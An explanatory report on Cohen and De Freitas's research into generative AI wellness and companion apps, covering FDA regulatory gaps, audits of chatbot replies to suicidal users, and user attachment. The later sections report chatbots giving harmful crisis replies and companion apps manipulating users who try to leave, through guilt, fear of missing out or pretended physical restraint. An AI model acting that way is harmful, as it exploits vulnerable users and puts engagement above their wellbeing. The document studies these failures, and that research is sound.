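# I. Glenn Cohen on generative AI wellness and mental health apps

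## Cohen's papers and why most AI wellness apps escape FDA review

I. Glenn Cohen is a professor at Harvard Law School who works on health law and bioethics. Since 2024 he has written a series of papers on generative AI apps that people use for emotional support. These apps run on large language models, so they compose a new reply to every message instead of choosing one from a script. In the United States, most of them go on sale without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates drugs and medical devices. Cohen's main co-author is Julian De Freitas, a psychologist at Harvard Business School whose experiments supply much of the evidence.

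De Freitas and Cohen began the series with *The health risks of generative AI-based wellness apps* (*Nature Medicine*, 2024), which is about what happens when people bring mental health problems to an app that no health regulator has checked. In a 2025 *NEJM AI* paper, they examined how a chatbot can leave an ordinary user temporarily open to harm, a state they call contextual vulnerability. Their *Unregulated emotional risks of AI wellness apps* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) considers whether users can grow so attached to an app that the attachment hurts them. *AI Therapists vs Companions* (*American Journal of Bioethics*, February 2026) examines the difference between a chatbot that offers therapy and one that offers company.

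This debate involves four kinds of software that are easy to confuse. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions on any subject, and emotional support is one of their many uses. Companion apps offer an ongoing friendship, romance or other personal relationship with a chatbot. Wellness apps are marketed for general well-being, such as less stress or better sleep, but not for diagnosing or treating disease. Clinical apps are marketed for diagnosis or treatment, which brings them under FDA regulation.

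Cohen and De Freitas write about wellness apps and companion apps, and loosely call both "wellness apps." According to Carly's *Why AI-based wellness apps may not be safe*, a news item from the British trade body EAPA, their *Nature Medicine* paper draws on an audit of companion apps. The series mostly leaves out general-purpose chatbots, although Cohen has written elsewhere about one medical use of them. In *When Patients Share Everything With an AI Chatbot*, Ajunwa, Parikh and Cohen (2026) weighed the benefits and risks of patients uploading their health records to a language model. CHAI's *Wellness Applications*, a testing guide from the Coalition for Health AI, has a wider scope and lists general-purpose models first among the software that people use for emotional support.

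### How the FDA decides what to review

Under US law, a medical device is a product whose maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease or other condition, or to affect the structure or function of the body. Software can qualify, so the FDA starts by establishing a product's intended use. The agency's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing paper for its outside advisers, describes intended use as the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labeling. Evidence of that intent includes the product's design, what those people say about it, and the circumstances in which they distribute it. In practice the claims matter most, because the FDA sorts wellness products by what their makers claim for them.

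An app maker that makes no claims about disease can avoid FDA review in two ways. The first is through the 21st Century Cures Act, which Congress passed in 2016. It excludes software from the definition of a device if the software is intended "for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease. The FDA has no device authority over such software. The second is through the FDA's own policy, currently set out in *General Wellness* (2026). Under this policy, the agency does not examine whether a product is a device if the maker intends it only for general wellness and it poses a low safety risk.

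Whether a use counts as general wellness depends largely on how the maker words its claims. Claims to manage stress, promote relaxation, improve sleep or boost self-esteem qualify because they don't mention a disease. A maker may name a chronic disease if the claim says only that the product, as part of a healthy lifestyle, "may help living well with" the disease or may help reduce its risk, and if the medical profession generally accepts the link. One of the FDA's examples is software that tracks sleep, work and exercise, which may help a person live well with anxiety. A claim that the same software helps treat an anxiety disorder would not count as general wellness.

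To assess risk, the FDA asks whether a product is invasive, whether it is implanted, and whether it involves an intervention or technology that could endanger people without specific regulatory controls. A chatbot is neither invasive nor implanted, but the third criterion is harder to apply. Read literally, it could cover software that gives a suicidal user a harmful answer. But the FDA's examples of products that fail all pose physical hazards (tanning lamps, implants, skin lasers, neurostimulators and tests that draw blood), and none of its examples, passing or failing, is a chatbot. The agency also warns that coverage by the policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective.

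Some products are devices but still go unreviewed. When the FDA judges a device to be low-risk, it may use enforcement discretion, meaning it chooses not to enforce the legal requirements that apply. It does this for software that gives psychiatric patients a coping "skill of the day". Woebot, a popular mental health chatbot, carried a disclaimer calling it "a non-prescription medical device under FDA enforcement discretion" that the agency had not evaluated, while its product overview promised evidence-based solutions that get people "onto a path to feeling better". *Digital Mental Health Tools and AI Therapy Chatbots* compares the two texts as an example of consumer confusion.

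Makers of other devices face more requirements. The FDA puts every device in one of three classes by risk, and generally exempts only the lowest-risk ones from review before sale. For a device of low to moderate risk, the maker usually files a 510(k) notification showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. If no equivalent device exists, the maker can file a De Novo request. High-risk devices need premarket approval, and their makers must demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently. For mental health software, the FDA looks for well-controlled trials, typically randomized against a sham or active control, because so many participants in behavioral studies improve on a placebo. After a device goes on sale, the manufacturer must report certain adverse events and product problems.

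### One chatbot, two claims

A company might sell a chatbot that talks users through breathing exercises and helps them reconsider gloomy thoughts, advertising it as a way to "reduce stress". Stress management is on the FDA's list of wellness uses and the claim names no disease, so the software probably falls under the healthy-lifestyle exclusion and is not a device. If someone disputed that, the company could rely on the general wellness policy, since the app doesn't touch the body or emit radiation. The company runs no trial for the FDA, does not register the product and has no duty to report harm to the agency.

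Suppose the maker then changes the app store description to say that the chatbot "treats depression". That is a claim to treat a disease, so the software meets the definition of a device, and neither the exclusion nor the wellness policy covers it any longer. The FDA has a regulation for computerized behavioral therapy, but the programs it has authorized in mental health contain no AI, and patients use therapy programs of this type alongside their usual care under a prescriber's supervision. A free-standing generative chatbot would probably struggle to show that it is equivalent to one of them. The remaining routes to market are a De Novo request or, if the FDA judges the risk to be high, premarket approval. Either would require clinical evidence for a particular group of patients. The maker would also need a plan for updates, because changes to a device can require a further application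 unless the FDA has accepted the planned changes in advance.

The program is the same in both cases. So is the chance that it mishandles somebody in serious trouble.

### Where the test breaks down

De Freitas and Cohen describe a regulatory "gray area" created by how people use wellness apps. Whatever the maker claimed, some users tell the chatbot about mental health problems, and some turn to it in a crisis. The apps sometimes answer in ways that raise the risk of harm. De Freitas and Cohen conclude that the US regulatory structure is poorly equipped for this, and they see similar difficulties for regulators in other countries.

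When a product does only one thing, its maker's claims are a decent guide to its risk. A recording of soothing music is the same for a severely depressed listener as for anyone else. But a generative chatbot answers any message, and the FDA describes generative AI products as ones that "provide unbounded outputs for a set of inputs". If the user of a stress app writes about wanting to die, the next reply is in effect a response to a psychiatric emergency, and nobody at the company chose the subject or the words. De Freitas and Cohen call these unplanned situations edge cases. Carly reports that they want makers to search for, test and disclose them.

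The FDA could, however, in principle infer a therapeutic purpose from an app whose every feature encourages users to confide in it, because intended use depends on design as well as claims. But it would still have to establish the maker's intent, and a few crisis messages among many ordinary chats are weak evidence of that. Gregory Curfman, executive editor of the medical journal *JAMA*, also pointed out in RAPS's *Experts question need for more regulatory scrutiny of digital wellness devices* that low-risk wellness software is not a medical device under current law, and that the agency has to follow the law. The FDA could still argue that a particular chatbot is not low-risk, but it would probably need Congress to act before it could regulate wellness chatbots as a class. De Freitas and Cohen themselves suggest a new category outside the device rules.

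### The earlier paper on "skating the line"

Cohen was working on this boundary before generative chatbots became common. *Skating the line between general wellness products and regulated devices* (Simon, Shachar and Cohen, 2022) described a business strategy in which a firm first launches a product as a wellness product, which needs no FDA review. The firm gathers users, data and revenue, and if the prospects look good, it seeks authorization for the product, or a version of it, as a device. David Simon and Carmel Shachar were then Cohen's colleagues at Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, which studies health law policy.

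Their main example, from mental health, is Happify, which sold a wellness app with "science-backed activities" and attracted many users. When the FDA relaxed its rules for digital psychiatric devices during the COVID-19 pandemic, the firm launched Ensemble, a prescription program for patients with major depressive disorder or generalized anxiety disorder, and kept offering its wellness services. Simon and colleagues thought the practice could be neutral or even good for users, and did not mean the phrase as an accusation. Lower regulatory costs let firms try more ideas, and small firms in particular can test a product before they have the money for FDA review. They argued that strict rules for all wellness products would favor companies the size of Amazon and Apple.

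Simon, Shachar and Cohen acknowledged that more unsafe or ineffective products reach the market than would under general review. They also saw a timing problem, which they compared to the sorites paradox, the puzzle about which grain turns a pile of sand into a heap. An epilepsy app may begin as a seizure diary, then add an algorithm that detects seizures, then perhaps one that predicts them. No single update is large enough to make the app a device, so the FDA may have no clear moment to step in until most of the risk has materialized. Even so, they wanted any new regulation to leave significant unregulated space for product development.

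In the 2022 examples, the firm moves its product from wellness into medical use over months or years and several versions. A user can do the same with a generative AI chatbot in one evening, without any update, and then go back to chatting about work. A regulator who waits for the firm's next version would miss this change. The 2022 argument for leniency also relied on the assumption that wellness products are mostly low-risk. The *Nature Medicine* paper challenges that assumption for generative AI, but it does not commit Cohen to abandoning the unregulated space for step counters and sleep trackers.

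### The FDA since November 2025

On November 6, 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met to discuss generative AI for mental health. By then the FDA had authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, none of them for mental health, and fewer than twenty digital mental health devices without AI. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools. The meeting was about medical devices, so it left out most of the apps that Cohen and De Freitas write about.

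The FDA asked the committee to discuss a hypothetical chatbot that conducts therapy at home. A clinician prescribes it to a patient with major depressive disorder who keeps refusing therapy but is willing to try software. Members saw probable benefits, above all earlier and broader access to care, according to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025). They wanted a clinician to evaluate the patient fully before prescribing the chatbot, and the clinician and patient to have a plan in case symptoms got worse. In trials, they wanted a stronger control than a waiting list, and they wanted developers to measure how often the software misses signs of danger.

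The FDA then asked about three progressively looser scenarios: selling the chatbot over the counter to people who already had a diagnosis, letting it diagnose and treat depression by itself, and letting it do so for several conditions related to sadness. The committee considered all three significantly riskier than the prescription version, and the last the riskiest. Members could imagine over-the-counter sale only for mild depression. A chatbot that makes its own diagnosis would have to rule out other illnesses and detect suicidal thinking, and they did not trust current systems to do this reliably. People like the intended user of that last version, who feels sad but has no diagnosis and has not seen a clinician, can already download wellness chatbots.

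The wellness boundary came up anyway in the public hearing. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a consumer app called Ash for stress and relationship troubles, argued that existing FDA frameworks address the major risks and that generative wellness products can remain in the low-risk group. He pointed to Ash's repeated notices that it cannot diagnose anyone. Diana Zuckerman, president of the research center NCHR, objected that wellness and mental health overlap and that a vulnerable user may move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. She also doubted that people who avoid therapy would heed warnings. She seems right about the warnings, since a notice changes what the maker has claimed but may not stop a distressed user from typing. Sneha Dave of Generation Patient went further and asked the FDA to regulate AI companions as medical devices. The committee asked for precise definitions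 to separate therapy from wellness functions.

None of this bound the agency, which had stated in its briefing paper that it was not proposing any policy change. Two months later, on January 6, 2026, it replaced its 2019 general wellness guidance and revised its guidance on clinical decision support software, as ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* (2026) notes. The wellness revision was mainly about wearables. According to Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026), the agency kept its two-part test but took a broader view of what is low-risk, so noninvasive products that estimate blood pressure or blood glucose can now count as wellness products under certain conditions. The regulatory position of a chatbot maker that promises only to manage stress is about the same as it was under the 2019 guidance.

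One passage in the FDA's discussion of sensors could still matter to chatbots. It disqualifies a product from wellness status if there is treatment guidance anywhere in its "user interface, or functionality". A chatbot's replies are arguably its functionality, and a reply to a depressed user can easily turn into treatment advice. But the passage appears among rules for products that measure the body, and it covers only guidance "intended to inform or direct medical management", so the answer again depends on what the maker intended.

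## How the apps respond to users in crisis

Researchers can study how a chatbot responds to suicidal users by reading real conversations or by running an app audit, in which they send prepared messages to a commercial app and grade its replies. Real conversations show how often people bring up a crisis and what words they use. An audit lets researchers send the same message to several apps, but it can't show how common such messages are because the researchers made them up.

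Real conversations are much harder to get because companies hold the logs and decide who may see them, so outside researchers often have to rely on what users share. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) describes a study of more than 35,000 conversation excerpts that Replika users had posted on Reddit. About 30% of the posts contained harmful replies, but this is not a failure rate for the app because users are more likely to post shocking exchanges than dull ones. Stanford SPIRALS, a research team that studies the use of chatbots for mental health support, analyzed the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. Such logs can show how a conversation goes wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

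### The study behind the 2024 warning

The *Nature Medicine* paper's account of crises comes largely from work that De Freitas did without Cohen. *Chatbots and mental health* (De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues, 2024) used both methods and added an experiment on consumers. The working paper by De Freitas and colleagues dates from August 2022, about three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the results are best read as a record of earlier apps.

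Studies 1a and 1b used conversations between consumers and two companion apps. One was Cleverbot, a chat program much older than ChatGPT. Of 3,200 Cleverbot conversations about mental health, 37% contained a crisis message, a category that covers homicidal as well as suicidal topics.

Carly also credits an audit with finding that around 3 to 5% of user interactions included explicit mental health content. But that figure describes what users chose to write, so it must come from real conversations, not an audit. De Freitas and colleagues also count crises by conversation in their abstract, so the figure is probably a share of all the conversations they sampled, not of all users or all messages. The 37% is a share of a much smaller group, the conversations that were already about mental health. If both figures hold for the same app, between one and two conversations in every hundred contained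 a crisis message. That share is small, but the total number of conversations is very large. OpenAI has estimated that more than a million people a week show suicidal intent when talking with its chatbots.

For Study 2, De Freitas and colleagues sent more than 1,000 crisis messages, some more explicit than others, to five companion apps. They graded more than half of the replies as unhelpful or risky. That figure includes replies that missed the point as well as those that encouraged harm, so the share of dangerous replies was presumably lower. Carly mentions one dangerous reply, in which a chatbot responded to suicidal thoughts by calling the user a coward.

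Consumers in Study 3 reacted badly to unhelpful and risky replies, and De Freitas and colleagues treat that reaction as a risk to AI companies' reputations. This gives companies a commercial reason to fix the problem, at least where customers can see it. The experiment measured what people thought of the replies, not how such replies affect someone in crisis.

### Screening for a single word

In an interview for Harvard Gazette's *Got emotional wellness app?*, De Freitas said that at least one app in the first tests had a filter that offered a mental health resource when a user typed the word "suicide". The apps were unprepared for other expressions of suicidal thoughts, or for users who wrote about wanting to cut themselves.

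A keyword filter normally compares each message with a list of words. If it finds a match, the app shows a prepared text. Otherwise the chatbot answers as usual. The filter doesn't assess the user's state of mind, so it can miss a person who writes about not wanting to wake up and show the prepared text to a student writing an essay on suicide statistics. It will also seem to work if a company tests it only with the obvious word, which is a good reason to vary the wording in an audit, as De Freitas and colleagues did. De Freitas added that companies often put little thought into such guardrails until something really bad happens.

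### Later tests of chatbots and models

In August 2025, another team published a test of 29 chatbots. According to Scienceline (2026), 24 were for mental health and five were general-purpose models, including ChatGPT and Gemini. The team sent each one a standard series of messages based on a clinical scale of suicide risk and graded the chatbot adequate, marginal or inadequate, depending on whether and how it intervened. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* reports that none of the 29 gave an adequate response, though some may have been graded marginal.

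In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, therapists read a crisis conversation with each of seven chatbots. Only three gave a specific number to call, and two of those three, Claude and a Character.AI chatbot, did not give one until two messages after the user had indicated suicidal thoughts. The therapists also wanted the chatbots to be more directive and to assess the user's risk properly.

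Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025), in *Between Help and Harm*, tested language models directly rather than through an app. The 2025 preprint and the 2026 article in *JMIR Mental Health* report the same study. They sent 2,046 messages from public mental health datasets to five models, three times each, and a language model graded the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). GPT-5-nano and DeepSeek-V3.2 rarely gave harmful replies, while GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4 Fast gave them much more often. All five handled indirect or ambiguous signs of risk poorly and relied on stock phrases.

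This design has some weaknesses. The grader was GPT-4o-mini, one of the five models tested, although its grades were within a point of the human experts' about 84% of the time. Only about 40% of the messages involved a crisis. Each model received a single message with no earlier conversation, which is not how people use a companion app. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues also found that experts disagree about what a crisis is. When one expert labeled a message as an anxiety crisis, another saw no crisis about half the time. People may therefore share some of the models' trouble with ambiguous messages.

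Chatbots have become better at responding to direct statements about suicide, but they still do worse when the signs of risk are less explicit. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* describes significant progress in how chatbots answer such statements in simulated conversations with young people. It also cites a test in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used the profile of a 13-year-old struggling with self-harm and got harmful content 44% of the time. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) covers tests of six major models by Mpathic, a Seattle company. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but struggled when the risk was subtle or emerged over a long conversation. Common Sense Media (2025), an advocacy group, likewise found that chatbots consistently missed warning signs of common mental health conditions.

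### Companion apps in 2026

Companion apps seem to have improved less. HealthDay's *Companion chatbots have fewer safeguards for teens than general assistant chatbots* (2025) covers a study of 25 chatbots by the physician Ryan Brewster and colleagues. All the general assistants had a content policy on self-harm, but only seven of the 15 companion platforms did.

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor to the De Freitas audit. The researchers, most of whom work for Singapore's media regulator, tested Character.AI and Replika through the apps' public interfaces, alongside four general-purpose chatbots. A language model played six characters, ranging from teenagers to an elderly widow, each in one version with suicidal thoughts but no plan and another with an explicit plan. The researchers collected 960 conversations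 of 20 turns each. A second model, GPT-5.4, marked every harmful behavior in the chatbots' replies, such as agreeing with a user's harmful beliefs, glorifying suicide or drawing the user away from other people.

| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviors |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% |
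| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The "Therapist", an obvious choice for a user who wants help, had the worst score. The companion apps also got worse as the danger grew. Replika averaged 6.0 harmful behaviors per conversation when the user had suicidal thoughts and 18.0 when the user had a plan, while GPT-5.5's average fell from 3.0 to 1.3. General-purpose chatbots were not always safer, however. Grok recognized the risk in 85% of its conversations but still scored about as badly as the companion apps.

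The exact percentages may be unreliable. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful behaviors, but they did not check GPT-5.4's grades of the conversations. Two of the six disagreed with the definition of "substituting professional care", the behavior that increased most in companion apps when the user had a plan. Liao and colleagues revised their definitions after this feedback. The grader came from the same company as GPT-5.5, and the simulated users wrote in a style typical of Singapore, which may have affected some chatbots more than others. Even so, a gap between 10% and more than 75% is probably too wide to be due to the grader.

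Crisis tests also don't capture everything that companion apps do for people. The review of suicide risk assessment cites a study by Maples and colleagues in which 3% of Replika users reported that their suicidal thoughts had stopped. The review suggests that chatbots may help indirectly, by easing loneliness. The study relied on users' own accounts and had no comparison group, but an audit with invented users would not find such people.

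### The audit of Ash

Real use may also be safer than tests suggest, at least for some apps. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, whose maker, Slingshot AI, spoke at the FDA hearing. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot, including Thomas Hull, who testified for the company. The other two are at Northwestern University and New York University.

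Ash has two layers of protection. Slingshot trained the chatbot on psychotherapy data and taught it to offer crisis resources when it detects risk. A separate classifier monitors the user's messages and can trigger a banner with crisis resources. The classifier works with a numerical representation of a message's meaning rather than keywords, and a language model then checks what it finds. Each layer can catch what the other misses. One user had invented a code of shapes and colors for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. When the user wrote only in code, the classifier did not react, but the chatbot interpreted the code correctly and offered crisis resources.

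Stamatis and colleagues sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share their data. A language model read every conversation four times and flagged 800 for possible suicide or self-injury risk. Ash's classifier had already caught 456 of these. Clinical psychologists reviewed the rest and confirmed a risk in 80. The chatbot had provided crisis resources in 77 of those 80. The three exceptions all involved possible self-injury without suicidal intent.

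The reported false negative rate of 0.38% is those three conversations divided by the 800 that the language model flagged. Divided by all 20,000, they come to 0.015%. The usual false negative rate would instead divide the misses by the number of conversations with a real risk, which is unknown because the psychologists did not review the 456 that the classifier had caught. The rate would be about 0.6% (3 in 536) if all 456 involved a real risk, and nearly 4% (3 in 80) if none did. The lower figure is much more plausible, since two separate systems had flagged those 456 conversations.

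There may be other misses, because the psychologists reviewed none of the 19,200 conversations that the language model had passed over. Stamatis and colleagues therefore call their figure a lower bound. The threshold for review was also stricter in December. The psychologists reviewed a September conversation if the model had flagged it in one of its four readings, but a December conversation needed flags in three. All three misses came from September, and the stricter threshold may partly explain why there were none in December.

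Ash did worse in the test sets. On one set of prompts about suicide and self-harm, it gave harmful replies 0.4% of the time, and 10% of the time when the tester added that the request was for a presentation. Stamatis and colleagues conclude that test sets can misestimate real-world performance. That is a fair point about invented prompts, but the tests and the audit measured different things. The tests used the chatbot without its classifier, and every prompt in that set concerned suicide or self-harm, whereas most real conversations did not. The audit also counted a conversation as handled if crisis resources appeared, whatever else the chatbot wrote, while Liao and colleagues counted harmful behavior even when a reply also contained good advice.

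The audit can't establish that companion apps are safe. Slingshot built Ash for mental health support and gave it an independent safety system, while a companion app may have neither that purpose nor such a system. Its users may also want something different, such as a romance or a character who never disagrees with them. Even for Ash, the audit covered only suicide and self-injury, not delusions, mania or violence toward others. The same method would work on Replika or Character.AI, but it would require conversations that their makers control.

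## Attachment, manipulation and humanlike design

Few users send a wellness app a crisis message, but attachment can develop through ordinary conversation. In their *Nature Machine Intelligence* paper, De Freitas and Cohen argue that apps built on large language models can foster extreme emotional attachments, much like those between people. They see two main risks. One is ambiguous loss, which is grief over a loss that is unclear or incomplete. For example, an update may change a chatbot's personality while the app stays on the phone and keeps the same name. The other is dysfunctional dependence, in which people keep using an app out of attachment even after it has harmed their mental health.

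De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that the apps encourage attachment by seeming human, validating what users tell them and adapting to each user, sometimes even agreeing with users who are wrong. He does not consider the attachment itself a problem, but it gives users something to lose and a reason to tolerate bad treatment. He compared this to staying in an abusive relationship.

In a May 2026 working paper, De Freitas linked this to attachment theory, the branch of psychology that studies bonds such as those between children and parents. The Harvard Business School AI Institute summarizes the paper in *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*. People who are attached to someone try to stay close, suffer when separated, seek comfort from that person under stress, and draw enough security from the bond to get on with their lives. De Freitas finds evidence of all four in users of AI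 companions, and the last is a benefit. The bond can become dysfunctional when the companion becomes unreliable, for instance after an abrupt update or a bad reply to a crisis. Companions also act as if they need care, so some users come to feel responsible for them.

### Replika's update of February 2023

The main evidence on loss comes from *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), which Cohen did not co-author. In one survey, 101 Replika users answered questions about eight relationships, including those with a close friend, a colleague and a favorite brand. They rated their Replika above everything except a close family member on closeness, support and satisfaction. In a second survey, 120 users imagined losing various things forever. On a 100-point scale of mourning, Replika scored 64, below a pet (75) but above every other item, including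 a favorite car, app or game character. Users expected to be about as disappointed at losing the app or the car as at losing Replika, so the difference was specifically in grief.

These users were probably unusually devoted. De Freitas and colleagues recruited the 101 participants from Reddit forums about Replika, and 72% had monthly subscriptions. The participants felt no closer to colleagues and acquaintances than to apps and brands, which suggests they were rather solitary. The surveys show how strong the bond can become, but they don't measure how common such bonds are.

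On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere, without warning. Companions that had flirted with users now answered "let's change the subject". The removal created a natural experiment, in which researchers could compare users before and after the change. In late March, the company restored the feature for people who had signed up before February.

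De Freitas and colleagues analyzed 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 to 141 a day, and positive ones from 24 to 60. The share of negative posts did not rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023. The researchers also read 100 posts that their software had classified as sad. Forty of these linked the sadness to losing a Replika, although the app still worked. This is close to what De Freitas and Cohen mean by ambiguous loss.

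The evidence on mental health is weaker. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, but the forums were also much busier. As a share of all posts, they rose fivefold, from 0.13% to 0.65%. Software identified them by searching for phrases such as "I feel alone", and nobody assessed the users themselves. Two of the researchers read 100 posts related to serious problems such as depression. Only 34 explicitly described a mental health struggle, though in 32 of those the user blamed changes in Replika. People who were upset were also more likely to post. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their work cannot establish causation.

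They therefore ran experiments in which users of companion apps imagined an update. Those whose imaginary companion turned cold scored 51 out of 100 on mourning, compared with 8 for those whose companion stayed the same. The option to restore the old version lowered the score to 39. Even an improvement, in which the companion gained the ability to talk to thousands of people and love hundreds at once, raised mourning to an average of 40, compared with 14 with no change. These experiments do show cause and effect, but only for expected grief, and people often predict their own feelings badly.

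### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

The closest evidence on dysfunctional dependence concerns what happens when a user tries to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, which signals to the app that they are about to leave. Users said goodbye in 23% of Cleverbot conversations and about 12% of those in two other datasets, and did so more often in long conversations.

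The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people classified 200 replies from each app. The paper's abstract calls the messages "real farewells", although they came from a simulated user.

The manipulative replies used one or more of six tactics:

- suggesting that the user was leaving too soon;
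- hinting at something the user would miss (fear of missing out);
- implying that the chatbot would suffer;
- pressing the user for an answer;
- ignoring the goodbye;
- writing as if the chatbot could physically hold the user back.

PolyBuzz used such tactics in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app, never used them. The paper's headline rate of 37.4%, or 374 manipulative replies out of 1,000, covers only the other five apps. Including Flourish lowers the rate to 31.2%, or 374 out of 1,200.

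The manipulation paper uses Flourish as evidence that manipulative design is avoidable, and De Freitas has a financial interest in the app. He co-wrote *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a report of a trial of Flourish. According to its disclosures, he advises the company and holds shares in it. The manipulation paper acknowledges funding from Harvard Business School but has no statement of competing interests. De Freitas may have acquired the shares later, and the two people who classified the replies agreed on every one from Flourish. His interest does not affect the 37.4% figure, but the paper should have disclosed any tie that existed at the time to readers of the comparison.

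The audit also can't establish why the replies were manipulative. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that companies may not know about particular tactics, but do know that they are optimizing their apps for engagement. Another possible cause is role-play. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and a possessive character in a romance may cling to the user because that is its role. Scientific American gives an example from the start of a relationship rather than the end of a chat. Two minutes after the researcher Claire Boine downloaded Replika, it wrote that it missed her and offered to send a selfie.

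### What manipulative replies do to users

To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion and then say goodbye. The companion responded with either a neutral reply or one of five tactics from the audit, and participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read the same manipulative replies, or a neutral one, from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

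| Reply to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterward | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Physical restraint | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Leaving too soon | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 70.0 |

The paper's claim that manipulation raises engagement "up to 14×" comes from the first two rows. Users sent an average of 0.23 messages after a neutral goodbye and 3.60 in the second group. The increase is 14.7 times the neutral average, which means the second group sent nearly 16 times as many messages. The multiple is so large partly because hardly anyone wrote again after a neutral goodbye. The absolute gain was 3.37 messages and about 80 seconds. The 14× figure also applies to only one tactic. The most common tactic in the audit, suggesting that the user was leaving too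 soon, roughly quadrupled the number of messages.

The successful message was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." Participants stayed to find out what that thing was. In a repeat of the experiment, the message raised curiosity from about 52 to 68 on a 100-point scale but left enjoyment unchanged at around 57. It worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen. Anger explained some of the extra messages in all five manipulative conditions, but it did not make people stay longer, apparently because they wrote a quick retort and left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the increase. Among 250 participants who wrote back, three quarters repeated that they were leaving.

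Participants thought the curiosity message more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but were no more likely to want to quit the app, complain about it to others or see the company sued. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that its polite tone hides the manipulation, whereas pleading and threats put people off. The neutral reply in this experiment was also a curt "Okay. That's all for now", while Jessie's had wished the user a calm and peaceful day. The curiosity message might have provoked some backlash compared with a warmer goodbye. If the result holds, companies can't rely on user complaints to expose their most effective tactic.

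These experiments provide little evidence about dysfunctional dependence. The participants were adults, in their forties on average, who met Jessie only once and had no existing bond with it. De Freitas and colleagues did not test teenagers or measure lasting harm. They showed that a chatbot can keep a first-time user in a conversation for another minute or so. It is still unknown whether the same tactics keep attached users in a harmful relationship for months.

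### Disclosure and the neutral default

Rules that protect vulnerable people usually apply to fixed groups, such as children or psychiatric patients. De Freitas and Cohen's *NEJM AI* paper is about contextual vulnerability, which can affect ordinary users too because it arises from the interaction between a user and a particular system. A healthy adult might ignore a pop-up that asks them not to close a window, but stay to comfort a chatbot that says it is lonely. A sign-up questionnaire would not identify this person as at risk.

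De Freitas and Cohen support requiring health apps to disclose that users are talking to an AI, which helps people decide how much to confide and how far to trust the advice. But they think disclosure can fail if the maker gives the chatbot a name, a face, feelings or a personal manner. A user may see these humanlike cues in every message after reading the notice once, and can respond to them even while believing the notice.

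The manipulation experiments support this point, though De Freitas and colleagues designed them for another purpose. They told every participant that Jessie was an AI, yet 43% of those who wrote back after a manipulative goodbye did so politely. One person, whom Jessie had just pretended to grab by the arm, offered to return "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) quote a Replika user who worried about what would happen to the companion if the conversations stopped: "My AI was real to me. I cared what happened to her". This user already knew that the companion was a program, so a notice would not have told them anything new.

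De Freitas and Cohen place chatbots on a continuum of perceived humanness. A nameless program answering in plain text would be near one end, and a companion with a face, a past and professed feelings near the other. Two apps with the same notice can differ greatly in how human they seem, so De Freitas and Cohen propose a neutral default, under which health chatbots would not be humanized without a reason. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that regulators could make companies justify any humanlike design and show that its benefits outweigh its risks.

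A neutral default is easier to apply to some products than to others. A stress app can teach breathing exercises without saying it loves the user. For a companion app, the humanlike personality is the product, so a strict neutral default would come close to a ban.

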